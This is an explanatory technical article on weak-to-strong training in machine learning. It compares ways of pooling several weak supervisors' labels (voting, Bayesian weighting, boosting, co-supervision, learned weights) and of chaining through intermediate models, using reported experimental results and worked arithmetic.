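# Pooling weak supervisors or chaining through intermediate models in weak-to-strong training

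## Several weaker supervisors and one stronger student

In weak-to-strong training, a machine learning model (the strong student) learns from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). The supervisor is worse at the task than the student could be if trained on correct labels. In ordinary supervised learning, the labels come from people or another source that is better at the task than the untrained model. OpenAI researchers proposed the experiment in late 2023 as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected later, when people would have to supervise AI systems whose work they could no longer check.

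Experimenters often have more than one weaker model available. They can pool the models by combining all of their labels into a single training set for the student. They can also chain the models, so that the weakest trains a slightly larger one, which trains a larger one still, and so on up to the student. Both methods extend the basic experiment, which has one supervisor.

### The basic experiment and its score

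Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took a small language model already trained on a large body of general data and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ground truth, the correct labels for a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, and they trained a larger pretrained model on those labels alone. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on ground truth to measure its ceiling, the score it could reach with perfect supervision.

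For language tasks, the supervisor trained on one half of each dataset and labelled the other half. Without the split, the supervisor would have labelled examples it had trained on, and the student would have received labels close to ground truth. These labels were soft, meaning probabilities such as "72% likely to be true". For chess puzzles, the label was the move the supervisor predicted was best.

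The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has made up 15 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

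PGR can vary greatly between tasks, even for the same pair of models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, for a PGR of 0.46. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the PGR was only 0.04. It fell below 0 when they added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, because the student then scored 62.2%, lower than its supervisor's 64.9%.

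PGR leaves out the student's score before fine-tuning, which can make a large difference. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report average scores over five multiple-choice benchmarks. The supervisor scored 52.6%, and the student reached 86.0% after training on the supervisor's labels, against a ceiling of 87.0%. By the formula above, that is a PGR of 0.97. But the student had scored 79.4% with no fine-tuning, which is already a PGR of 0.78. They use a different score, Recovery, which measures improvement from the untrained student's result and is 0.87 for the same run. Their Recovery figures are therefore not comparable with PGR figures from other work.

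Several supervisors bring a further complication, since PGR changes with the supervisor whose score goes into the formula.

### Why the student can beat its supervisor, and why it may not

The student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor, which is odd because training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter student. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve.

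Part of the explanation is that the student already has much of the relevant knowledge. A large pretrained model has been trained on millions of science questions, arguments and jokes, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of the things it knows about the task it should use. Burns and colleagues checked that this does not depend on the model having seen the answers in its pretraining data by using AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a vision model pretrained on unlabeled images. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42.

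The other part is that some mistakes are hard for the student to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple linear classifiers built on a language model's internal features. In one version, each supervisor used only a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce every error the supervisor made. The students gained very little. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched that of the first version. The students ended up far more accurate than their labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. They also added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the noise was added, discarding the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

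Li and Cai (2026) formalize this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. For a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels, they split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and therefore inherits, and a remainder it filters out. In their simplest example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two hypothetical cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on the direction of the large errors. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so the exact result does not carry over, but the example still shows that a supervisor's accuracy does not by itself determine how useful it is for training a student.

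Theorists do not yet agree on why the student outperforms its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier accounts by the advantage they assume the student has: greater capacity, heavier regularization (a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely), or training that stops early. It then analyzes a case with none of these advantages, in which supervisor and student fit the same kind of linear model and the student trains until it converges.

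But with unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly becomes a copy of the supervisor, and PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this when the gap between the two models was large. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the training data was over. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training, but finding that moment requires ground truth labels, which a real user would not have.

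They also made imitation trivially easy by adding a sentence revealing the supervisor's verdict to every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

Studies disagree somewhat about how often copying happens in less contrived conditions. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. But *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that strong models picked up the weak model's mistakes and that the weak model's accuracy limited theirs. In its experiments, models such as GPT-4o-mini learned from the written outputs of weaker ones, which contain more to imitate than a yes or a no. Burns and colleagues also warn that their own results may be too optimistic, because their students had never practised predicting small language models, whereas a future system trained on human writing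 will be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

### Pool, chain and direct transfer

A single supervisor may be too weak. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time to get supervisors of different accuracy, then had each one teach the same student. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further below the ceiling. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline on chess puzzles as the student grew, but on language tasks PGR rose with student size. Where a wide gap does hurt, one can try to improve the labels by using more supervisors, or cross the gap in smaller steps through intermediate models.

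The idea of smaller steps is older than the experiments and comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People with enough time might be able to check the work of a system slightly more capable than they are, but would have little hope of checking the work of a far more capable one. So they could align the slightly more capable system first, use it to help align the next, and continue upward. Burns and colleagues trace this proposal, which they call bootstrapping, to writings by Paul Christiano and others from 2018 onward. In their own trials, it helped on chess, helped little on language tasks, and did not help with reward models (models that predict which of two answers people prefer).

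Michael Dickens objects to the proposal in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025). He argues that AI companies who plan on it are conceding that they cannot solve the alignment problem themselves, and are staking the outcome on a technique nobody has ever used. Experiments that chain today's models cannot answer this objection, because they can only show whether supervision keeps its quality as it passes from weaker to stronger models.

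In this example, models A, B, C and D increase in size, and D is the strong student. The arrows show what each model learns from.

| Arrangement | Who learns from what |
|---|---|
| Direct transfer | ground truth → A; A's labels → D |
| Pool | ground truth → A, B and C, each separately; combined labels of A, B and C → D |
| Chain | ground truth → A; A's labels → B; B's labels → C; C's labels → D |
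| Staged training | ground truth → A, B and C, each separately; A's labels → D, then B's labels → the same D, then C's labels → the same D |

Direct transfer is the same as the basic experiment. It can start from any of the three smaller models. C is usually the best single supervisor, so direct transfer from C is a much harder baseline to beat than direct transfer from A.

In a pool, D trains once, and the experimenter has to decide what to do when A, B and C disagree about an example. In a chain, this problem doesn't arise because B, C and D each train on labels from only one other model. B and C are intermediate models, each first a student and then a supervisor. The chess experiment by Burns and colleagues used a chain like this, with two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest, and a new set of 50,000 puzzles for every step. The four models therefore needed 50,000 puzzles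 with correct answers and 150,000 without, whereas direct transfer would have needed only 50,000 without.

### Who has access to ground truth

The table doesn't show that each supervisor in a pool usually has its own access to ground truth, while in a chain only A gets correct labels. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), which describes a pooling method, makes weak supervisors in the standard way, by fine-tuning small models on correct labels. In a chain, everything B and C know about the task, beyond what they learned in pretraining, comes through A.

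B and C are different models in the two arrangements, even if they start from the same pretrained weights. If C reaches 80% accuracy when it trains on ground truth, and A reaches 60%, the pool includes labels that are 80% correct. The C in the chain learned from B, which learned from A, so it will probably fall short of 80%. If the pool produces the better student, the reason may simply be that its B and C were trained on extra correct labels.

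Which of these cases is realistic depends on what the models stand for. Li and Cai have in mind supervisors that exist independently of one another, such as domain experts, hand-written rules or several AI judges. A pool is natural there, since each source has its own competence. But if A stands for the best judgement people can offer, nobody has correct labels for training B and C on the questions that A gets wrong. A chain is still possible. A pool is too, if B and C first learn from A's labels, but that would be a chain that ends in a pool.

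Filtering labels can also bring ground truth back into a chain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chess chain in which each student becomes the next supervisor, and at every step they kept only the labels most likely to be right. They selected these with a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is correct. Training this network requires examples with known answers, so their chain continues to use ground truth after the first model and gets more help than the plain chain in the table.

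### One student taught in stages

Staged training resembles both of the other methods, and some authors describe it in similar words ("progressive", "iterative"). As in a pool, the supervisors do not learn from one another, and as in a chain, the supervision improves step by step. It differs from both in that a single student goes through all the steps and keeps what it has learned so far.

Liu and Alahi propose a weak-to-strong method for image recognition. The student first learns from a generalist supervisor, as in direct transfer. Then a set of specialists, each competent in part of the domain, labels the data. For each image, the method picks the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current prediction. It discards labels that look unreliable, fine-tunes the student on the rest, and repeats the process with narrower specialists. On the OpenAI vision benchmark, this beat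 a single supervisor by more than 15%. Because the student helps choose its own supervisors, however, a confident early mistake can lead the method to pick a specialist that shares it.

Most other work on staged training comes from model compression, which aims to fit a large model's abilities into a small one. *Learning Lightweight Object Detectors via Multi-Teacher Progressive Distillation* (2023) argues that a small student learns better from one teacher at a time than from all of them together. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, sort the training problems from easy to hard and give the easiest to the weakest teacher. They found some support for this on school mathematics problems. When a half-billion-parameter student trained on the easy problems, it reached 44.0% with a three-billion-parameter teacher and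 43.2% with a seven-billion-parameter one. When it trained on the hard problems, it did slightly better with the larger teacher.

Those differences are small, and compression is the reverse of weak-to-strong training. In compression, a strong teacher's answers may be too sophisticated for a small student to learn from, and a weaker teacher gives simpler ones. A strong student doesn't have this problem with weak labels. If it gains from training on its supervisors' labels in order from weakest to strongest, the reason must be different. For instance, the later, better labels might correct errors it learned from the earlier ones.

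## Pooling: methods for combining the supervisors' labels

When several supervisors label the same examples for one student, some of their labels will conflict. Suppose A and B label a statement true and C labels it false. The experimenter could train the student on the majority label, give C's label extra weight because C is more confident or usually more accurate, or use only C's label because C specialises in that kind of statement. Each method produces a single student, which can later supervise a larger model if the experimenter wants to combine pooling with chaining.

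Researchers have tried all of these methods since early 2024, nearly always with peers (supervisors of similar strength) or specialists (supervisors that are each good at a different part of the task). None of the experiments below pools graded supervisors like A, B and C in the earlier example, where each model is larger than the one before. The experiments can therefore show what a pool gains from variety, but not whether a weak supervisor's labels are worth adding to those of a much stronger one.

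### Voting and averaging

In a vote, the answer that most supervisors give becomes the label. Averaging their probabilities also takes their confidence into account. If supervisors A, B and C put the probability that a statement is true at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the student trains on a soft label of 0.6.

The experimenter can instead keep the three labels apart, compute the student's loss (its penalty for departing from a label) on each one, and average the losses. For classification this changes nothing. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

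loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

Here yₖ is the label's probability for class k, and pₖ is the student's. The loss is linear in y, so the average of the losses on three labels equals the loss on their average. Li and Cai add that if a student's predictions are linear in its labels, training it on a mixture of the supervisors' labels gives the same predictions as training a separate student for each supervisor and mixing the students' predictions in the same proportions.

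Early results were mixed. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) tested two narrow forms of pooling, both within one small chat model, Qwen-1.8B. The last layer scored 0.749 alone and the second-to-last 0.683, but a vote among the layers scored only 0.717, since weaker layers can outvote a better one. Combining the answers from 11 runs of the model, which differed through random sampling, worked better. Each run used an oversight procedure meant to help a weak supervisor answer well. The combined answers scored 0.768, and a student trained on them scored 0.851.

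*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* tested averaging with models from five families, GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, BLOOM and TinyLlama, each with between 0.8 and 1.4 billion parameters. They learned from 5,000 correctly labelled SciQ examples to judge whether an answer to a science question is right, then labelled another 5,000 for a student about seven times their size, Qwen-7B. Their accuracies were similar, from 68.5% to 73.1%, but any two of them agreed only about three-quarters of the time. A student trained on the averaged labels of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, with a loss term that reinforces its own predictions, was 83.1% accurate. Training on OPT's labels alone gave 84.1%.

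Written answers are harder to combine because text can't be averaged. In the same work, the supervisors also extracted details, such as restaurant names, from requests to a home assistant and wrote them as text. The simplest pooling method was to train the student, Llama-2-7B, on every supervisor's text separately. With five supervisors, the student scored 71.6, compared with 70.2 for the best student trained by a single supervisor. The best supervisor scored 68.0, and the ceiling was 74.8.

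Keeping the labels separate would also allow each one to carry a marker identifying its supervisor. The user could then set the marker at test time, for instance to the supervisor they trust most. None of the methods in this section does this. The home-assistant student saw up to five different texts for the same request, with no marker to show which supervisor wrote each one.

The alternative is to choose one text as the label. Each supervisor generates its five most likely texts, all supervisors score every text by the probability they assign to it, and the text with the highest weighted total becomes the label. With three supervisors the student scored 70.3, but with five it scored only 67.1. The experimenters suspect that TinyLlama, one of the two added models, caused the drop. Yet TinyLlama was the second-best supervisor of the five, at 67.6. A student trained on its texts alone scored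 66.7, slightly worse than TinyLlama, so its mistakes may have been unusually easy to copy.

### Weighting labels by confidence

Two supervisors' labels can average 0.5 because both are near 0.5 or because one is near 0 and the other is near 1. The Bayesian method is meant to preserve this difference between uncertainty and confident disagreement by training the student to output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability.

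For each class k, the student produces a positive number αₖ. Its predicted probability for the class is αₖ / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of these numbers over all classes. Outputs of 2 and 2 for "true" and "false" give each class a probability of 50%, as do outputs of 50 and 50, but the second pair represents far more evidence. The numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

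The loss for a label of class k is log α₀ − log αₖ, plus a penalty that pushes misplaced evidence back towards an uninformative state. The experimenters compute this for every class and weight it by the probability that the supervisor gave that class, so a confident label counts for more than a hesitant one. They then add up the results over supervisors, using weights fixed in advance.

The first part of this loss equals −log(αₖ / α₀), which is ordinary cross-entropy on the student's prediction, so without the penalty the method would reduce to averaging. This may be why the method and averaging perform almost identically on SciQ until the self-training term is added. That term treats the student's most likely answer as one more label and gives it more weight as training goes on.

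| Labels used to train the student | 3 supervisors | 3, with self-training | 5 supervisors | 5, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 80.8% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Average | 81.6% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| FlyingSquid | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 86.6% |

FlyingSquid is an older method that estimates each supervisor's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the supervisors, without correct labels. The first row shows the result for the single supervisor whose student had the highest test score, a choice a real user could not make. Without self-training, none of the pools of five beat that result. With self-training, the Bayesian pool of five beat it by 2.3 points. The ceiling was 89.8%.

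The published comparison uses PGR, which makes the gain look larger. The Bayesian pool has a PGR of 0.83, and the best single supervisor, OPT, has 0.71. But OPT was less accurate than BLOOM to begin with, so its student had a wider gap to recover. BLOOM's student was slightly more accurate than OPT's, yet its PGR is 0.68. For a pool, the experimenters compute PGR against each supervisor and average the results. Against the strongest supervisor alone, the Bayesian pool's PGR is about 0.81.

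Using confidence with written answers takes an extra step, because supervisor and student may split words into tokens (the units a language model reads and writes) differently. The method multiplies the supervisor's token probabilities to get a probability for the whole word. If a supervisor writes a word as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the word gets 0.72. The method then gives the student's tokens probabilities that also multiply to 0.72, with lower values for tokens the student is less sure of. On the home-assistant task, the Bayesian student of five supervisors scored 72.1 with self-training and 71.8 without. Training on the separate texts scored 69.4 with self-training and 71.6 without. Scores varied by more than a point between runs, so the method's 0.2-point advantage without self-training is negligible.

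### Boosting

Averaging takes the supervisors as they are, whereas boosting trains new ones to make up for the failings of those before them. The classic version, AdaBoost, trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight each time to the examples that the last one got wrong. The final answer is a vote in which more accurate classifiers count for more. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, adapt this to language models by treating each token of an answer as an example of its own. They proceed as follows:

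1. Give all n answer tokens in the correctly labelled data a weight of 1/n, and measure εₚᵣₑ, the error of the weak model before any fine-tuning.
2. Draw tokens at random according to their weights, and train a new copy of the weak model to predict only those tokens. The rest of each answer serves as context.
3. Measure the copy's weighted error ε. If it is not below εₚᵣₑ, stop.
4. Give the copy a voting weight of α = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(εₚᵣₑ/(1 − εₚᵣₑ)).
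5. Multiply the weight of every token that the copy got wrong by e^α, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

The second logarithm in step 4 makes boosting workable here. AdaBoost requires every classifier to be right more than half the time, which is hard when there are thousands of possible tokens. The standard correction for many classes adds a term that grows with the number of classes. Here that term is much larger than the differences between copies, so all of them get nearly the same weight. Agrawal and colleagues instead compare each copy with the untrained model. If that model is wrong on 80% of tokens, a copy with 50% error gets a weight of 1.39, a copy with 60% error gets 0.98, and a copy with 80% error would get zero.

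To label a new question, each copy gives its probabilities for the next token. The method multiplies each copy's probabilities by its voting weight, adds the results across copies, and draws a token from the total. All copies then continue from the same text. For multiple-choice questions, the option closest to the finished answer becomes the label.

The main experiments used boosting to combine at most five copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student. ARC contains school science questions, Quartz contains questions about how one quantity affects another, and Math-mc contains multiple-choice mathematics questions. In the "easy to hard" rows, the supervisors learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones.

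| Test | Student of one supervisor | Student of the boosted pool | Ceiling | Student trained only on the supervisors' correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Quartz | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| Math-mc | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 62.9% |
| ARC, easy to hard | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% | 45.4% |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Math-mc, easy to hard | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% | 49.0% |

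The last column matters because these students, unlike those of Burns and colleagues, also trained on the correct labels used to train the supervisors. On Math-mc, adding the single supervisor's labels did not improve on training with those correct labels alone, while adding the boosted pool's labels improved the student's score by two points.

PGR again depends on which weak score is used as the baseline. On ARC, the single supervisor scored 54.0% and the boosted pool 57.0%. The boosted student's PGR is 0.87 when measured from the single supervisor's score and 0.71 when measured from the pool's. Much of the gain comes from better labels, and only part from the student outperforming the pool.

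An earlier version of the paper, by Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), also covers smaller models, for which the gains are less dependable. They tested 15 pairings of Pythia models on Quartz. When a 410-million-parameter model supervised a one-billion-parameter student, boosting gave no gain in a single run (55.1% with or without it) and an average gain of 0.2 points over three runs. On the easy-to-hard split, the pairings of 160 million with one billion parameters and 410 million with 1.4 billion did slightly worse with boosting. With the smallest supervisors, most scores stayed near 50%, which is chance on these two-option questions. On SciQ, also with supervisors that had learned only from easy questions, boosting made the smallest GPT-2 supervisors more accurate but did not improve their largest students.

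The reverse also happened with a 410-million-parameter supervisor and a 2.8-billion-parameter student. Boosting didn't make the labels more accurate (55.3%, down from 55.9%), but the student improved from 55.7% to 59.0%. These differences are small and come from few runs, but they fit Li and Cai's argument that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how much it helps a student.

The voting weights are essential. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five boosted copies of the three-billion-parameter model equal votes, accuracy on Quartz fell from 81.3% for a single copy to 76.0%, and on Math-mc from 61.7% to 56.3%. Each later copy trains mainly on the tokens that earlier ones got wrong, so it may do poorly on the rest.

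All the supervisors in a boosted pool are peers, copies of one model that differ through training. They can share one set of correct labels, and the method needs no separate model to judge their answers, but it requires training up to five copies and running all of them for every token of every label. Uzunoğlu and colleagues criticize ensemble methods in general for needing multiple teachers and repeated queries, and prefer to filter the labels of a single supervisor.

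### Assigning each example to one supervisor

Votes and averages work best when most supervisors are right. If only one of eight supervisors can identify birds, the other seven will outvote it on every picture of a bird. Liu and Alahi designed co-supervised learning for this case. The usual solution would be a router, a small model that learns which supervisor to use, but it needs correct labels to learn from. Co-supervised learning has the student choose the supervisor instead.

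The method alternates between assigning supervisors and training the student, much as the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics alternates between guessing hidden variables and fitting a model to the guesses. Here the hidden variable is the part of the domain that an image belongs to. To find the specialist closest to the student's current answer, the method picks the supervisor z that maximizes

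p(z | image) × p(student's current answer | image, z)

The first factor is the probability that the image falls in that supervisor's field, which can be set equal for all supervisors. The second is the probability that the supervisor assigns to the student's current answer. The student then trains on the chosen supervisor's answer, which may differ from its own. A student might identify a picture as some kind of bird but not identify the species, and that is enough to select the supervisor that can.

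Two filters then remove doubtful labels. Both rely on local students, which are extra copies of the student that each train on one specialist's labels:

- *Teacher-student consistency* keeps a label only if the specialist and its local student roughly agree.
- *Local-global consistency* keeps it only if the local student also roughly agrees with the main student.

In the experiments, "roughly agree" meant agreement within the top three classes. Each pass removes only a small share of the labels, but the effect builds up over the rounds.

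Liu and Alahi designed the supervisors to be specialists. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they divided the classes among two supervisors with 500 each, then four with 250, then eight with 125. Each supervisor used AlexNet's image features and a final layer trained for only one pass over the data to keep the supervisor weak. The student was a final layer on top of DINOv2, a much stronger vision model, and was trained on 40,000 images.

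If a perfect judge chose the supervisor for each image, accuracy would rise by more than five percentage points with each doubling of the number of specialists. The method achieved about two-thirds of that rise. The gain of more than 15 points over a single supervisor, mentioned earlier, is measured in PGR and was achieved with eight specialists and both filters. Part of that gain comes from how the task was divided. An image sent to the right specialist has 125 possible labels instead of 1,000, so a student that can identify the broad group has already done part of the labeling.

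DomainNet sorts pictures by style, so its supervisors were divided by style instead. In the first setup, one supervisor covered clip art, quick drawings and sketches, and the other covered infographics, paintings and photographs. In the second, six supervisors covered one style each. PGR rose over that of a single generalist by 17 points with hard labels and 14 with soft labels. Going from two supervisors to six helped most when the filters were on.

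Liu and Alahi tested their method only on image recognition, where it is easy to divide a dataset by class or style. They leave open whether the method also works for language.

### Learning the weights during training

The methods so far either fix each supervisor's weight in advance or, in boosting, calculate it from correct labels. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, have the student learn the weights as it trains. They studied supervisors that must label unfamiliar data, like a radiologist reading scans from a new type of machine. A single supervisor often fails badly at this. When an AlexNet trained on clean ImageNet photographs labelled corrupted ones, the student ended up worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types of corruption.

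Supervisors' performance also varies more on unfamiliar data. Models that differ only in their random training seed perform about equally on familiar data, but some perform much better than others when the data changes. The user doesn't know which ones, so the student has to learn which supervisors are better.

Their method, RAVEN, starts with the examples on which all supervisors agree, and trains the student on these with equal weights. (Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested selecting labels on which two teachers agree.) It then uses all the examples and alternates between adjusting the supervisors' weights and adjusting the student, both to minimize the same loss:

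loss = Σᵢ θᵢ × (student's loss on supervisor i's labels)

The weights θᵢ add up to 1, and each supervisor has the same weight for every example. Changing the weights reduces the loss fastest when it favours the supervisor whose labels best match the student's current predictions. If the student were untrained, that supervisor would be almost arbitrary, and the student would then learn to match it even more closely. The first stage helps because it trains the student on the uncontested examples, which makes its predictions a better basis for weighting the supervisors.

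Equal weights gave an average PGR of 0.10 and RAVEN gave 0.16 across wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images, each with a shift between the supervisors' training data and the student's. Starting with the uncontested examples but keeping equal weights gave 0.11, and learning the weights from the start gave 0.14, so most of the improvement comes from learning the weights. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. Jeon and colleagues also tried separate weights for each example, but these worked less well.

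The older methods were run on the same tasks, so this is one of the few direct comparisons. The table shows PGR on image tasks.

| Method | ImageNet, no shift | Shifted data, supervisors differ by seed | Shifted data, different architectures | Shifted data, different training sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Equal weights | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
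| Bayesian | −0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Co-supervised | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RAVEN | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first two columns, co-supervised learning had five to seven specialists, while the other pools had three supervisors. RAVEN reached 0.69 and 0.19 when it had as many supervisors as co-supervised learning. So co-supervised learning kept its lead on ImageNet, where Liu and Alahi developed it, but it helped little with supervisors that differ in architecture, which don't specialize in separate fields.

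The Bayesian method fared worst. Its student performed worse than the supervisors on ImageNet and in all seven pairings of language models that Jeon and colleagues tried on product reviews and medical exams. They wrote their own implementation, which may explain some of the poor results. The method did better than equal weights when the supervisors differed in architecture or training data, as they had in the original experiment with five model families.

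RAVEN's advantage was also smaller for the largest students. On product reviews, a student with 8 billion parameters reached 71.1% with RAVEN and 68.6% with a single supervisor, against a ceiling of 72.2%. RAVEN beat a single supervisor by only 0.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter student and by 0.2 points with a 70-billion-parameter medical model, which remained almost nine points below the ceiling with either method.

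In most of these tests, the supervisors were peers that became unequal when the data changed. This setup is closer to a graded set than any other in this section, though nobody knew the supervisors' order beforehand and their differences did not come from size.

### Scoring the student's own answers

In all the methods above, the student imitates the supervisors' answers, but the supervisors can instead judge the student's answers. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* added a small version of this after its main training on the home-assistant task. The student wrote several answers to each request, and the five supervisors scored each answer by how probable they found it. The student then trained to prefer the answer with the highest weighted total over the one with the lowest. The student's score rose from 72.1 to 72.4, and it improved in each of three runs.

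Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, go further and use the supervisors only to adjust how the student learns from its own attempts. The student answers a problem, and a verifier (a program that checks answers) rewards it if it is right. From this, ordinary reinforcement learning computes a gradient g, the direction in which to change the student's scores for each next token. The supervisor is a smaller model that has already been through reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. Comparing its token scores with those it gave before that training yields a second direction, d, which represents what the supervisor learned. The method then strengthens the part of g that lies along d:

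new g = g + λ(d · g)d

With λ at 0.5, that part grows by half and the rest stays the same. If g is zero, the new g is also zero, so the supervisor cannot pull the student towards an answer that the verifier doesn't support. The method also strengthens g where it points directly away from d, which helps the student depart from its supervisor when doing so earns rewards. It phases this in because the student's departures are less reliable early in training.

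In the multi-teacher experiment, four Qwen3 models, each with four billion parameters, specialized in different types of puzzle, such as working out who is lying or reaching a target number by arithmetic. A student with eight billion parameters trained on all four types together. Each problem involved only the specialist for its type, so the experimenters never had to combine two models' judgments of the same answer. They also knew in advance which specialist to use for each problem, whereas co-supervised learning has to estimate this.

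The student solved an average of 58.8% of the puzzles across five points during training. The specialists averaged 44.7% on their own types, and the student beat all four of them. But the verifier has the correct answers, so this experiment is not strictly weak-to-strong training. When every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, g is zero and the specialists' guidance has no effect.

In a comparison run with only the verifier's correct feedback, the student averaged 47.7%, so adding the specialists raised the average by about 11 points. A second run used only the specialists and trained the student to match their token probabilities on its own answers. The student improved quickly, then levelled off near the specialists' performance, averaging 43.1%.

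## Weighting supervisors of unequal strength

Among supervisors of unequal strength, the strongest is usually right when a weaker one contradicts it. The weaker supervisors' labels can still improve a pool, depending on how much weight the labels get and whether those supervisors make the same mistakes as the others.

Suppose three supervisors answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. If each is right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and exactly two are right on another 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 percentage points better than any one supervisor.

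Now suppose A is right 60% of the time, B 70% and C 80%. Their average accuracy is still 70%, and a majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, so adding A and B makes the labels slightly worse than using C alone. A and B outvote C on 18% of questions, and C is right on just over half of these.

### When weaker supervisors can change the label

Giving C a larger vote solves this problem. Nitzan and Paroush found the best weights in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, recount. If errors are independent and "yes" and "no" are equally common, a supervisor with accuracy p should get a weight equal to its log-odds:

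weight = log(p / (1 − p))

This gives A a weight of 0.41, B 0.85 and C 1.39. A and B together weigh less than C, so the weighted vote always returns C's label. The vote is right 80% of the time, and no other way of combining the three labels does better.

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so other cases are easy to check. A's odds of being right are 1.5 to 1 and B's are 2.33 to 1, which multiply to 3.5 to 1. C's odds are 4 to 1, so C's answer should be used even when A and B both disagree with it. If C were only 75% accurate, its odds would be 3 to 1, and A and B should overrule it when they agree. The best rule would then be a majority vote, which would be right 76.5% of the time. If A and B were both 70% accurate and C were 80% accurate, a majority vote would be right 82.6% of the time.

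Adding several much weaker supervisors improves accuracy only a little. Four supervisors with 60% accuracy should overrule supervisor C, which has 80% accuracy, only when all four agree, and the five together reach just 80.5%. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with only two supervisors, the weighted vote always follows the better one.

Setting these weights requires estimating each supervisor's accuracy from questions with known answers. In the example, C should outvote A and B together only if it is more than 77.8% accurate, and telling 77.8% from 80% takes at least several hundred questions. The formula breaks down with very few questions, since a supervisor that answers three out of three correctly gets infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. Even with perfect estimates, this would give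 A 0.1, B 0.2 and C 0.3, so A and B together would tie with C. They point out that the cautious rule cannot exploit a single very good expert as the log-odds rule can, which is a drawback when supervisors differ in strength.

### Using agreement to select labels

A and B can't improve on C's labels by voting, but they can help show which of C's labels to trust.

| Who agrees | Share of questions | How often C is right |
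|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 36% | 93.3% |
| B and C, against A | 26% | 86.2% |
| A and C, against B | 20% | 72.0% |
| A and B, against C | 18% | 53.3% |

If the student trains only on the questions where all three supervisors agree, 93.3% of its labels are correct, but it loses almost two-thirds of the data. If it ignores A and trains on every question where B and C agree, it keeps 62% of the questions, with 90.3% of the labels correct. Requiring A to agree as well therefore raises label accuracy by three percentage points but removes more than 40% of the labels on which B and C agree.

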